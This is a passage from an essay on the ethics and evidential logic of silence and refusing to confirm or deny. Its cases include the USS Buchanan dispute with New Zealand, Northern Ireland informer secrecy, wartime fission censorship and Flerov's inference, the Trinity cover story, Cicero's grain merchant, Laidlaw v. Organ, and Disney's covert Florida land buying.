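Two American rulings of 2025 illustrate these conditions. According to the Justice Department's summary of *Leopold v. FBI* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell in February rejected the FBI's refusal to confirm or deny in a case about presidential records that Donald Trump had allegedly removed, destroyed or flushed down a toilet. The FBI said that an answer could interfere with law enforcement, but Howell found no pending case and, as FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Feb. 10, 2025* (2025) notes, little prospect of one, because Trump was probably immune. A refusal can therefore lose its justification when the reason for it no longer applies. In July the D.C. Circuit, which had decided *Phillippi*, ruled for agencies that had refused to confirm or deny having records on the surveillance and "unmasking" of 48 current and former members of the congressional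 intelligence committees, according to the Justice Department's summary of *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2025).

### USS Buchanan

The United States has long refused to say whether any particular warship carries nuclear weapons. In *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant* (2012), the nuclear-weapons analyst Hans Kristensen traces the policy to the 1950s, when officials wanted to avoid protests during port visits in Europe. They later argued that it protected against terrorists and complicated Soviet planning. Kristensen thinks the real aim was always access to foreign ports. The policy let American ships visit countries that banned nuclear weapons without anyone having to admit that the visits and the bans were incompatible.

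David Lange's Labour government, elected in New Zealand in July 1984, refused to accept this. It banned ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. *Friendly Fire* reports that around three-quarters of New Zealanders polled opposed nuclear weapons in their harbours, but just as many supported the alliance with the United States and Australia.

Accounts differ over what the ban required of the Americans. Cronic, in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, writes that a ship could dock only if the Americans had confirmed that it carried no nuclear weapons. Kristensen calls this a common misunderstanding, and says that New Zealand's government only had to make up its own mind and announce its decision. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific*, written at the time, shows that the ban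 began as government policy, with a bill to follow, though Cronic and Kristensen both describe it as a law from the start.

According to Kristensen, the Americans would still have objected. If New Zealand admitted only the ships it judged to be free of nuclear weapons, its decisions would reveal what it had concluded about each ship. The American policy could conceal which ships carried nuclear weapons only if well-informed hosts also kept quiet.

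In early 1985 the United States asked to send the destroyer USS Buchanan to New Zealand. New Zealand had suggested a ship that could not carry nuclear weapons, but Kristensen says the Americans chose the Buchanan, which could carry nuclear anti-submarine rockets, because a plainly harmless ship would not have tested the ban. New Zealand's officials advised that the Buchanan was "most unlikely" to be nuclear-armed. This was not enough for Geoffrey Palmer, the deputy prime minister, who told The Spinoff's *'Turd in a punchbowl'* that the advice was "inherently ambiguous". NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand* records that the government refused the visit on 4 February.

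As the Americans intended, New Zealand learned nothing about the Buchanan from their refusal to confirm or deny, but its government could decide whether to admit the ship without new information. Suppose one visiting ship in ten carries nuclear weapons and the Americans refuse to answer for all of them. The chance for any given ship remains 10%. A port without a ban can ignore that risk, but a port that will accept a risk of only 1% has to turn away all ten. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand makes waves for US Navy*, Lange's government would not accept a ship if there was any prospect of nuclear weapons aboard, so even "most unlikely" was too much. The Los Angeles Times (1985) concluded that in practice the ban excluded every American ship able to carry nuclear weapons, whether or not it had any.

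Uniform silence thus created the same problem for unarmed ships as for armed ones, though truthfully saying that they carried no nuclear weapons would have got most of the unarmed ships into port. The NZ Herald reports that Mike Moore, a Labour politician who was later briefly prime minister, suggested that the American embassy ask to send a conventionally powered ship and "tell David [Lange] privately" that it had no nuclear weapons on board. This would have worked once, but by the second or third visit Lange would have taken the lack of a private assurance to mean that the ship was armed.

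The Americans punished New Zealand instead. They cancelled joint exercises, cut back intelligence sharing and, in effect, removed it from the alliance. Cronic reads declassified documents as showing that New Zealand itself mattered little to the American military, but that officials feared other allies would copy it. The dispute spread anyway, triggering an election in Denmark in 1988. In 1990 Sweden's governing party decided to enforce the country's existing ban, after a study found that American warships had routinely carried nuclear weapons into Swedish ports.

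The Swedish finding bears on who was misled. The Americans had said nothing false to Sweden. But a Swedish citizen who knew about the ban and saw American ships in the harbour would naturally have thought they carried no nuclear weapons, because her government was letting them in. If ministers suspected otherwise and kept quiet, they were the ones misleading her, and the American policy made that easy.

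In 1992 the United States removed the last of these weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. It still refused to confirm that any particular ship was unarmed with them, and 20 years later Kristensen complained that the navy was "pretending ambiguity where there is none". There is a case for the policy, since if the navy had answered "no" for 20 years and later put weapons back on some ships, its first refusal to answer would have revealed them. But its sailors were missing port visits to protect a secret that the navy might never need again. No American warship visited New Zealand between the dispute and 2016, when Prime Minister John Key approved a visit by USS Sampson.

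### Refusing as a personal rule

In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers whether a person could use the same method, which he calls "Glomarization", to keep secrets without ever lying. He thinks it works for narrow subjects. If someone asks whether he wrote a certain book that doesn't have his name on it, he can say that he never answers such questions, and they will understand.

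He doesn't think it works as a general rule. Suppose he spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from federal agents, and a friend asks what he was doing. "I can't confirm or deny what I was doing last night" reveals nothing only if he also says it after every evening he spent at home reading. He has to protect what he calls his counterfactual selves, the people he would have been if the evening had gone differently, and so many of them might have something to hide that he could never answer anything. The agents also won't know about his habit, and learning of it won't sway them.

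A refusal to answer is uninformative only to people who know that it is a policy. If the man in the garden is digging a pool and refuses on principle to say so, the woman may well conclude that he has something to hide. If she does, his refusal has misled her. He can correct this by telling her about his policy. The navy didn't need to explain its policy because everyone already knew about it.

Perfect consistency may not be necessary. For one sort of conversation, Yudkowsky suggests saying aloud that one may be about to pick a random number and will act evasively if it is zero, even with nothing to hide. When secrets are rare, a little of this evasiveness is enough to make an evasive answer weak evidence of a secret. If a person has something to hide in 10 conversations out of 1,000 and is also evasive in a tenth of the other 990, the chance that an evasive answer hides something is only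 about 9%. She gets most of the protection of always being evasive, with about a tenth of the awkwardness. Because she has announced the practice, she doesn't deceive anyone by being evasive when she has nothing to hide.

Refusing to confirm or deny still has considerable drawbacks, many of them for other people. *The surprising costs of silence*, a paper whose abstract Yudkowsky quotes, reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants. People who had to choose between leaving something out and telling a well-meant lie often thought the omission was more ethical, while the people they were talking to often thought the lie was. A friend who asks how someone's evening was, and is told only that they have a policy of not answering, may also think a well-meant lie would have been more ethical.

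People also struggle to keep to a rule of never confirming or denying, because they are tempted to break it when the truth is flattering. A novelist who never comments on anonymous books will be tempted to deny writing the dreadful ones, and after a few denials, her silence about a good one effectively confirms that she wrote it. Panetta gave in to a similar temptation when he praised the drone strikes.

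Yudkowsky admits that he would lie to Nazis who asked whether he had Jews in his attic, since refusing to answer would get the attic searched. He therefore proposes a weaker rule, that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and completely honest about when they would lie. But a hostile questioner could ask him when he would lie in order to find out what he is hiding, so he asks everyone, guilty or innocent, to refuse such questions when they come too close to the facts. The rule therefore still requires uniform refusal, but of questions about when someone would lie. That would be easier to achieve because people seldom ask such questions, but it depends on a convention that hardly anyone has heard of. Yudkowsky himself worries that the idea is too subtle to work.

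### Refusing to answer for wrongdoing

A uniform refusal treats all secrets the same, including crimes. ACLU of DC's *Connell v. CIA* argues that agencies are tempted to abuse the Glomar reply because it lets them defeat a request without explaining why the contents of any record should stay secret. According to the Justice Department's summary of *Ezeah v. FBI* (2025), a man requested complaints against the FBI agent who had interviewed him, and the bureau would neither confirm nor deny that any existed. The reply protects agents only if the bureau gives it whether their records are clean or bad, so it also shields agents whose conduct the public has good reason to ask about.

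The consequences have been much graver in Northern Ireland. British governments have long had a policy of neither confirming nor denying whether particular people informed for the state during the Troubles, the conflict of the late twentieth century. Deb, Murray and Tan (2025), in *Legacy Issues*, accuse them of using it as a blanket policy to conceal the part state agents played in some of the worst events.

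In one case, a gunman shot Liam Paul Thompson dead in Belfast in 1994. His inquest opened the next year and was still unfinished in 2024. The coroner agreed that certain documents should stay secret, but wanted to release a "gist", a short summary written to protect sensitive information. The Secretary of State for Northern Ireland objected that any gist would either confirm or deny that informers were involved. The chief constable was willing to accept a revised version.

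In December 2025, five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously ruled against releasing either version (*In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State*, 2025). They held that a court should start from the minister's assessment of the harm to national security, unless it is irrational or otherwise unlawful, and then weigh that harm against the reasons for disclosure. Those reasons were weak here, partly because the inquest had missed a legal deadline and could no longer reach a verdict. The judges suggested a statutory inquiry, which could examine the secret material in private. Courts therefore do not have to uphold the policy in every case, although a minister who invokes it starts with a large advantage. Grainne Teggart of Amnesty International told The Irish Times that refusing to confirm or deny was "policy, not law" and that the government was misusing it to block the truth (*UK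 court rules against release of Troubles-era information in far-reaching judgment*, 2025).

Another case is that of Stakeknife, an army spy in the IRA's internal security unit whom investigators have linked to at least 14 murders and 15 abductions. A £40 million police investigation concluded that his work had probably caused more deaths than it prevented, but the government wouldn't let the investigators name him. Most people believe he was Freddie Scappaticci, who died in 2023. In February 2026 a committee of MPs urged the government to name him (The Independent, *Westminster committee urges Government to formally name Stakeknife*). The government replied that it could not yet respond because of continuing litigation and the Thompson judgment (The Independent, *Government's continuing refusal to name Stakeknife 'deeply insulting' to victims*).

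The usual defence of the refusal is that one exception would undermine every other refusal. This is true if the exceptions are for people who were not informers. If the government denied that particular people were informers whenever it honestly could, its silence about anyone else would put that person in danger. But the government needs to treat people alike only when the public cannot otherwise tell them apart. It could adopt a rule of confirming or denying whether dead suspects were informers if investigators have tied them to murders. Its silence about a living person would reveal no more than it does now, because the rule would not cover the living. Future informers might still worry about being named after their deaths, but the MPs said they had been assured that naming Stakeknife would neither endanger current agents nor deter new ones.

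Naming him would tell the victims' families little that they don't already believe. As with the Glomar Explorer, the government is mainly withholding its own admission. The Soviet government had reasons not to want such an admission, but the families have been asking for one for years.

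## Atomic research in the Second World War: a silence that was noticed

In the summer of 1940, America's nuclear physicists stopped publishing on the splitting of uranium atoms, which they had written about freely until then. Nobody had asked them a question, but two years later a Soviet lieutenant looking through foreign journals noticed that the papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin about it.

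### How the physicists went quiet

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, a process called fission. If each split releases enough neutrons to cause others, a chain reaction follows, which can run a power station or set off a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilard's attempts to keep the subject out of print.

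When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep his work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, that physicists might decide to hold back their results and that he would send a cable if they did. Weeks passed without a cable. The French concluded that the Americans had probably dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published the discovery that fission releases neutrons. Given what Szilard had written, they had read his silence more or less correctly, since the Columbia group had not yet agreed to wait. It did so a few days later.

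At the end of March Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to the journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, but Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared that his team would struggle for money if others published first. Like the film studios with decent films, each laboratory stood to gain by disclosing what it had while the others kept quiet. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

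American physicists were slow to accept secrecy after war broke out. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper of his own on nuclear reactors. In late May Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent him a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, using the element later named plutonium, though Turner didn't realise it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret. Weart writes that this implied an official move to withhold papers was under way, but there was no such move. A month earlier, at a meeting of the government's uranium committee, an admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves, and the government had done nothing more. Turner held his paper back, and Szilard seems to have persuaded him partly with a true statement that suggested something false.

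In June the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had produced neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. Fission researchers as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then begun asking editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, Breit usually circulated each doubtful paper to his colleagues and then told the editor what they had decided. They let harmless papers through and withheld the rest. APS News (2024) describes one withheld paper, a report on element 94, now called plutonium, that Glenn Seaborg and three colleagues submitted in January 1941 and that appeared in 1946.

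Weart thinks that publishing one withheld result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. A senior colleague asked Fermi not to publish this, and he reluctantly agreed. German scientists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, which they could never get enough of. Even so, the Columbia physicists didn't deceive the Germans. They withheld the result before the Germans made their mistake, so they can't have been trying to preserve that mistake.

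### What Flerov could infer

Georgy Flerov had a personal reason to watch the American journals, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron striking it. JF Ptak Science Books quotes the American physicist Herbert York, who cites the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that the lack of any American response to the report helped convince the Soviets that something was going on.

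By 1942 Flerov was serving in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's short profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

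This is reasoning by elimination, and its steps are easy to reconstruct. Fission research was unlikely to have run out of questions, because the field had produced several major discoveries in two years. Many physicists had left for other war work, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. But a shortage of physicists should have reduced the number of papers on every subject, not eliminated one subject altogether. The remaining explanation was secrecy, and the most likely reason to keep fission secret was a weapon.

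The strength of the inference depends on how likely the papers were to disappear without a secret weapons programme. Suppose Flerov had put the chance of an American programme at 10%, and the chance that such a programme would make the papers disappear at 90%. If the chance of their disappearing otherwise was 5%, their absence raises his estimate to 67%. If wartime disruption made that chance 50%, his estimate rises only to about 17%.

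The last step, inferring a weapons programme from the secrecy, would have been wrong in the summer of 1940. Breit's committee worked without the government, so the silence was evidence only that some physicists feared a bomb. By 1942 the government was building one, so Flerov was right about the programme, although the silence that led him to it had started earlier and for a different reason.

The censorship was public. TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, to keep militarily useful research from the enemy. This was closer to openly declining to tell than to giving a cover story. Covering every science might have made the silence about fission less conspicuous, but the same TIME column mentioned that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret. American physicists noticed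 the change too. *Openness and secrecy* (2012) quotes the physicist Gaylord Harnwell, who wrote after the war that free research in nuclear physics had "ceased abruptly in 1941".

People easily give Flerov's letter too much weight because it makes a good story. Soviet agents in Britain had been reporting since the autumn of 1941 that British experts thought a uranium bomb feasible. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small weapons programme in late 1942 and early 1943. Scientific Russia says that the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Even in September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, was pleading with the head of the secret police for more support. Missing papers may reveal that there is a secret, but spies could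 also find out things that Flerov could not, such as how to make plutonium.

### A list of words for thirteen thousand editors

Physicists could control their own journals, but the press had been writing about atomic bombs for years. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was common knowledge after the discovery of fission that such a bomb had come closer to reality.

On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the United States Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station. *Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) reproduces the note's wording. Price asked editors not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or fission, the military use of radioactive materials or cyclotrons, or any of nine elements, including uranium and rhenium. The system relied on cooperation, and the Office's *Code of Wartime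 Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) called each station manager "a voluntary censor".

Some of the nine elements had little to do with a bomb, so an editor could not have told from that part of the list which ones mattered. Whether or not Price intended it, this was a small instance of uniform silence. But he had to tell thousands of editors what to keep out of the news, so the rest of the note revealed that there was something about atomic energy to hide. He also couldn't enforce his request reliably, and by September 1944 staff of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had compiled a list of 77 violations.

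Newspaper readers also had clues. In August 1941 the *New York Times* reported a complaint from the president of the National Association of Science Writers that the government was censoring news, especially about uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily. He said "no scientist dares discuss what he is doing". After Pearl Harbor the paper mentioned a horse named Atom Smasher more often than actual atom smashers, and the phrase "uranium atom" all but vanished from its pages until 1944.

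Albert Leffingwell, an advertising man who wrote as Dana Chambers, put the clues together in a thriller, *The Last Secret*, published in early 1944. In it, a physicist recalls a newspaper report about uranium-235 in which someone complained that the government had "shut down further news of it". The physicist adds that 1,600 or 1,700 of his colleagues are racing the Nazis to release the energy in the atom. Leffingwell may have had a physicist friend, but much of his material was in the newspapers, including the report that the news had stopped.

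### The editor who said that stopping would look suspicious

Price's office had not at first considered fiction. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an agent sent to destroy an enemy's atomic bomb. The editor, John W. Campbell, had supplied the physics in a series of letters. Within days of the issue's cover date, a counter-intelligence agent visited Campbell's office. *The Astounding Investigation* (Berger, 1984) draws on the investigators' file, which records that Campbell took full responsibility and that investigators watched Cartmill's mail.

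According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Cartmill, Cleve*, Campbell persuaded the officials that the story used only material available in public libraries. An intelligence officer at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium works in Tennessee, still objected that the story collected it all in one place, and Campbell received a stern letter telling him to comply with the code.

Campbell's answer is uncertain. *The New Yorker* interviewed him in August 1945, and *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, an online discussion, quotes the interview. In this version, Campbell wrote back that atomic bombs had been a regular subject in his magazine for years and that suddenly dropping them would look suspicious, and the army agreed. The fan magazine *Scientifictionist* (1946) repeated the claim. *A Requiem For Astounding* (Rogers, 1964) prints a 1961 letter in which Cartmill remembered a bolder version.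 Campbell had told Cartmill that officials tried to make him promise to publish nothing more on nuclear fission, and that he told them to "go fly their atoms".

All these accounts probably go back to Campbell himself, who, according to Rogers, was immensely pleased by the affair. The New York Review of Science Fiction reports that no record of his reply is available and that no more atomic war stories appeared over the next year. Atomic technology did still appear in an Isaac Asimov story of August 1944, which Rogers describes as depending on atomic generators, but that issue may already have been in preparation when the letter arrived. On this evidence, Campbell seems more likely to have stopped publishing stories about atomic bombs than to have talked the army out of its request.

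His reported argument is sound, whether or not it succeeded. Pentagon officials reasoned similarly in 1962, when they hesitated to stop the Discoverer announcements on their own. But the argument applied only weakly to *Astounding*, because a gap there would have had an innocent explanation. Several of the magazine's best-known writers, including Asimov, had gone to do naval research and mostly stopped writing fiction. A German reader would also have had to follow the magazine closely to notice the gap.

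In April 1945, just after Superman survived a cyclotron blast in his newspaper strip, the Office of Censorship asked the publishers to drop atomic energy from the series, and they cancelled a new run of strips. Far more people read Superman than the *Physical Review*, but few of them are likely to have deduced anything from the change.

### Working without being told

About 130,000 people helped to build the bomb, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, and most of them didn't know what they were building. At Oak Ridge, young women sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles within set limits. Nobody told them the machines were separating uranium. Managers told them the work would help win the war and that they must not talk about it.

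An operator in this position knew that her employers were keeping something from her, so she was uninformed but mostly not deceived, unlike the Lockheed employees whose own colleagues later misled them. Her managers would have deceived her if they had told her a false purpose when she asked, such as making synthetic rubber.

The secrecy was also less complete than its reputation suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project, which pioneered or refined the practice of dividing up secret information, still led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Some leaks were among family members, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*.

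When the operator took the job, she agreed not to be told its purpose, but she may not have agreed to whatever the purpose turned out to be. A volunteer in a drug trial agrees not to know whether her pill is the drug or a placebo, but the doctor has told her what each might do to her. The operator had no such list of possibilities. Because the army ran the site during a war, she could reasonably guess that she was helping to make a weapon or something else soldiers needed, and her consent plausibly covers that. Whether it also covers a bomb that could destroy a city depends on whether she would have seen such a bomb as one more weapon or as a different kind of thing.

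It also matters why the managers kept quiet. If it was because German spies might be listening, the workers' ignorance was a side effect. If it was because workers would have walked out on learning the truth, the managers were using silence to get labour they would otherwise have been refused, and a general promise not to ask questions doesn't excuse that. The first reason seems to have been the main one at Oak Ridge. Neither reason justifies silence about danger. A worker who agrees not to be told what a substance is for hasn't agreed to be kept unaware that it could poison her, and a manager can warn her without mentioning a bomb.

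Flerov learned something from the missing papers because he knew the field and what should have been published. Most of the people directly affected by the project had never opened a physics journal, so they could infer nothing from the end of publication and depended on what officials chose to tell them.

### The Trinity statement

Before dawn on 16 July 1945, the project detonated a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in a test codenamed Trinity. People saw the flash and felt the blast many miles away, so officials could no longer rely on silence. The commander of a nearby air base announced that a remote ammunition store had exploded without hurting anyone. He added that the army might need to evacuate a few civilians because of gas shells caught in the blast.

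Officials had prepared the cover story before the test. Those who wrote it were lying, even if some of the officers who passed it on didn't know the truth. The officials had a strong reason for secrecy, since the United States was still at war with Japan and had not yet used the bomb. Refusing to explain would have been honest, but it would have made reporters more curious about an explosion that many people in the state were already discussing.

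The announcement mentioned gas shells so that families would have a reason to leave, though a false one, if radioactive fallout forced an evacuation. The army evacuated nobody, so ranchers downwind had an official explanation for the explosion and no reason to worry about the dust that settled on their land. An Oak Ridge operator could at least wonder what she was making, but a rancher who believed the announcement thought he already knew what had happened.

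The government withdrew this story much sooner than the Discoverer one. Three weeks later, after the bombing of Hiroshima, it announced that the explosion had been a test of an atomic bomb. It did not warn the families downwind about the fallout.

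## Buying and selling without saying why: Rhodes, New Orleans and Disney's Florida land

While governments at war keep quiet because an enemy may be listening, buyers and sellers usually do so because the truth would change the price. Each side knows this about the other, so both expect some silence. Nobody haggling over a carpet, for example, announces the most he would pay. People have long asked how much a buyer or seller may hold back, and a famous version of the question concerns a cargo of grain.

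### The grain merchant

In *De Officiis* (*On Duties*), the Roman statesman Cicero imagines a famine on the island of Rhodes, where grain is selling at very high prices. An honest merchant arrives from Alexandria with a shipload of grain. On the way he passed other grain ships bound for Rhodes, but the Rhodians don't know about them. He would tell them if he thought silence was wrong, but he isn't sure that it is.

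Cicero presents the two sides through two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Diogenes thinks the merchant may keep quiet. In his view, a seller must disclose any defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent anything, but otherwise he may get the best price he can. Antipater thinks the buyer should know everything the seller knows. He argues that human beings are born to serve one another, so the merchant should not conceal from hungry people that plenty of food will soon be available.

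Diogenes replies that not telling someone something is different from concealing it. He isn't concealing the nature of the gods from Antipater by not telling him about it, though Antipater would gain more from knowing that than from knowing the price of wheat. When Antipater appeals again to the fellowship between human beings, Diogenes asks whether this fellowship abolishes private property. If it does, he says, people should give their goods away instead of selling them.

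The comparison with the gods is weak. Diogenes makes no money from Antipater's ignorance of theology, whereas the merchant gets his price only because the Rhodians don't know about the ships. The point about property is also weak, since the merchant could announce the ships and still own his grain, though he would have to sell it for less. But Antipater's principle is hard to accept as it stands, because it would require a shopkeeper to tell each customer that the shop across the road is cheaper.

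Cicero adds the case of a man selling a house that he alone knows to be full of vermin and built of rotten timber, and decides against both sellers. He grants Diogenes that merely staying silent isn't concealment. On his definition, a person conceals something when he tries, for his own profit, to keep it from people who would benefit from knowing it. This is broader than physically hiding something, as the man does when he stretches a tarpaulin over his hole. A merchant can conceal the ships in Cicero's sense just by keeping quiet at his stall, if he does so to profit from his customers' ignorance.

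Anyone who spots a valuable book on a market stall and pays the marked price also does wrong under this definition. Cicero would probably have accepted this. He praises Quintus Scaevola, who asked the price of a farm, told the seller that it was worth more, and paid 100,000 sesterces extra. Cicero reports that people agreed this was honest but didn't think it was shrewd.

Roman judges had punished sellers of houses for staying silent. Claudius Centumalus sold a building without telling the buyer that the augurs, the priests who watched the sky for omens, had ordered him to pull down the parts that blocked their view. Marcus Cato ruled that he must compensate the buyer for his loss. Cicero reasons that if Cato was right, the grain merchant was wrong. That doesn't quite follow, because Claudius's buyer got a worse building than he thought he was buying, while the Rhodians got good grain but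 misjudged how much it would cost a few days later.

The French jurist Pothier thought the merchant was wrong anyway. A long note to the US Supreme Court's 1817 decision in *Laidlaw v. Organ* translates his discussion. He concedes that most writers on natural law sided with Diogenes and saw the merchant's profit as a fair reward for arriving first and risking his cargo at sea. They also pointed out that nobody blamed the biblical Joseph for buying up a fifth of Egypt's corn without warning the Egyptians of the coming famine. In Pothier's example, a cask of grain sells for 100 livres today, and the merchant is certain that it will sell for 20 in two days. Pothier argues that the merchant can't seriously believe the grain is a fair equivalent for the 100 livres, because the money will keep its value and the grain won't. He admits that no court would listen to the buyer's complaint.

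Pothier gives too little weight to the reward for speed. If every captain had to announce the ships behind him, the first to arrive would earn little more than the last, and the next starving city might wait longer for its grain. But this justifies a high price only for the grain that people eat before the fleet arrives. A family that expects the famine to go on may spend its savings on a month's supply when it needs only enough for two days. Most of the harm from the merchant's silence comes from this overbuying, and captains would have enough reason to hurry without the profit from it.

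The Rhodians could perhaps have protected themselves. As with the unreviewed films, they should have been suspicious when the captain didn't say that no other ships were coming, but they would have done better to ask him.

### A question about the news

In February 1815 a tobacco seller in New Orleans did ask. On the night of the 18th, three men brought news from the British fleet that American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty. One of the men published it in a handbill at eight the next morning, a Sunday. But a brother of one of the three told Hector Organ that morning. Organ was negotiating a tobacco purchase, and the brother had a share in its profits.

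Soon after sunrise Organ called on Francis Girault, a partner in Peter Laidlaw & Co., about 111 hogsheads of tobacco priced at $7,544.69. Girault hadn't heard about the peace. He asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ, according to the sellers' lawyer, said nothing. They completed the sale, and Girault handed over the bill between eight and nine. The peace then raised the value of the tobacco by 30 to 50%, or roughly $2,300 to $3,800. Laidlaw's firm took the tobacco back, and Organ sued. The trial judge told the jury to find for Organ, because there was no evidence that he had said or suggested anything to make Girault think there was no news.

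In a one-paragraph opinion, Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to volunteer what he knew, because it would be hard to set limits to such a duty "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But neither side may say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other". Whether Organ had done so was a question for the jury, so the court set aside the verdict in his favor and ordered a new trial.

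Any seller would have expected such silence from a buyer if Girault had asked nothing. But Girault had asked, which made Organ's silence a response, and the lawyers disagreed about what it meant. Ingersoll, for the sellers, called it equivalent to a false answer. Key, for Organ, replied that Girault could just as well have taken it as a yes, and had given up any right to an answer by not insisting on one.

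Key's argument works if Organ visibly declined to answer. Suppose Girault thought there was one chance in 20 that a buyer had news, that buyers with news would keep quiet, and that nine in ten buyers without news would say so. About one in three silent buyers would then have news, and a careful seller would check for it before selling. The argument fails if Organ laughed, or started counting hogsheads as though the question needed no reply, because a seller would take that for a no. The record doesn't show how Organ responded, so Marshall had good reason to want a jury.

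His remark about equal access is less convincing. By eight o'clock anyone in New Orleans could read the handbill, but soon after sunrise mainly people who knew the three men could get the news. Key attributed Organ's advantage to "rising earlier in the morning", but it owed at least as much to Organ having a business partner whose brother was one of the three men.

### Project X

The Rhodian merchant and Organ kept quiet about events that other people had caused. In Florida in 1964 and 1965, agents for Walt Disney's company kept quiet about the company's own plans, and so about why they were buying land.

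Disney wanted a second Disneyland in the eastern United States, with enough land around it to keep away the cheap hotels and shops that had crowded round the first. Robert Foster, a company lawyer, did much of the buying. According to Vagnini's friendly account in the company's own magazine, *How Walt Disney World Found Its Home in Florida*, seven people at the company officially knew about "Project X" at the start. Foster travelled as "Bob Price", and Disney's brother Roy registered at a Miami hotel as "Roy Davis", which matched the initials on his luggage. A Miami lawyer, Paul Helliwell, took options on the larger tracts in his own name. When this drew too much attention to him, the buyers set up companies to hold the land, including Reedy Creek Ranch Lands, Tomahawk Properties, the Latin American Development and Management Corporation and the Ayefour Corporation, apparently a pun on Interstate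 4, which crosses the site. The Paris Review's *Walt Disney's Empty Promise* (2020) puts the number of companies at five, and Florida Memory, the state's archive site, puts it at nine.

In about 18 months, Disney bought more than 27,440 acres for roughly $5 million, an average of about $180 an acre. Sampson (2006), in *Emily Bavar Spills the Beans*, puts the average price of land at the time at about $185 an acre, so the sellers got roughly what other buyers would have paid. According to The Walt Disney Company, a nearby acre sold for $131,000 shortly after the announcement. That is more than 700 times the average price Disney had paid, but the company presumably mentions this single acre because its price was so extraordinary, so the sale can't show how much the average seller missed.

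When people asked questions, the buyers mostly said little. The owner of a store on the edge of the site told the Orlando Sentinel that his customers admitted they were from California "but that's all they would say". In June 1965 Helliwell confirmed the purchases and promised 5,000 jobs, but he would not name his client.

Disney and his buyers did more than keep quiet. When a local recognised Walt Disney on an early scouting trip, Disney denied knowing anyone of that name, a lie that can't have fooled many people. The company name Reedy Creek Ranch Lands suggested that the land was for cattle. Foster sometimes flew home through St Louis to visit his mother in Kansas City and didn't hide it, and people soon decided that the buyer was McDonnell Aircraft, which had its headquarters in St Louis. Roy Hawkins, the buyers' property consultant, sent people postcards of Boeing while on a trip to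 Seattle, and a rumour about Boeing followed. Foster would have visited his mother whether or not anyone was watching, but Hawkins's postcards, like the bluffer's trunk, were meant to mislead.

The false rumours probably cost the sellers little, because Boeing was also rich, and an owner who thought it was the buyer had good reason to ask for a higher price. The rumours mattered more to the neighbours, since someone deciding whether to build a motel beside the site would want to know whether to expect tourists or aircraft engineers.

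### How the Sentinel named Disney

The Orlando Sentinel's *We Say* (1965) names McDonnell and the Hercules Powder Company as the early favourites among the suspected buyers, followed by Ford, Lockheed, Boeing and Howard Hughes. The Miami Herald's *The secret Florida land deal that became Walt Disney World* reports that others guessed at an atomic energy laboratory. When Disney's name first came up, it strengthened the case for Hughes, because many people thought that secret buying was how Hughes operated. This reasoning from silence was sound, but its conclusion was wrong because Disney, who usually welcomed publicity, had a special reason to avoid it this time.

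People had said that the Douglas company would use the site for work on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. The Orlando Sentinel's *How Our Mystery Grew* explains that Douglas won the contract but announced that it would do the work in California, which ruled it out as the buyer. The other aircraft firms were still considered possible buyers until better evidence pointed elsewhere.

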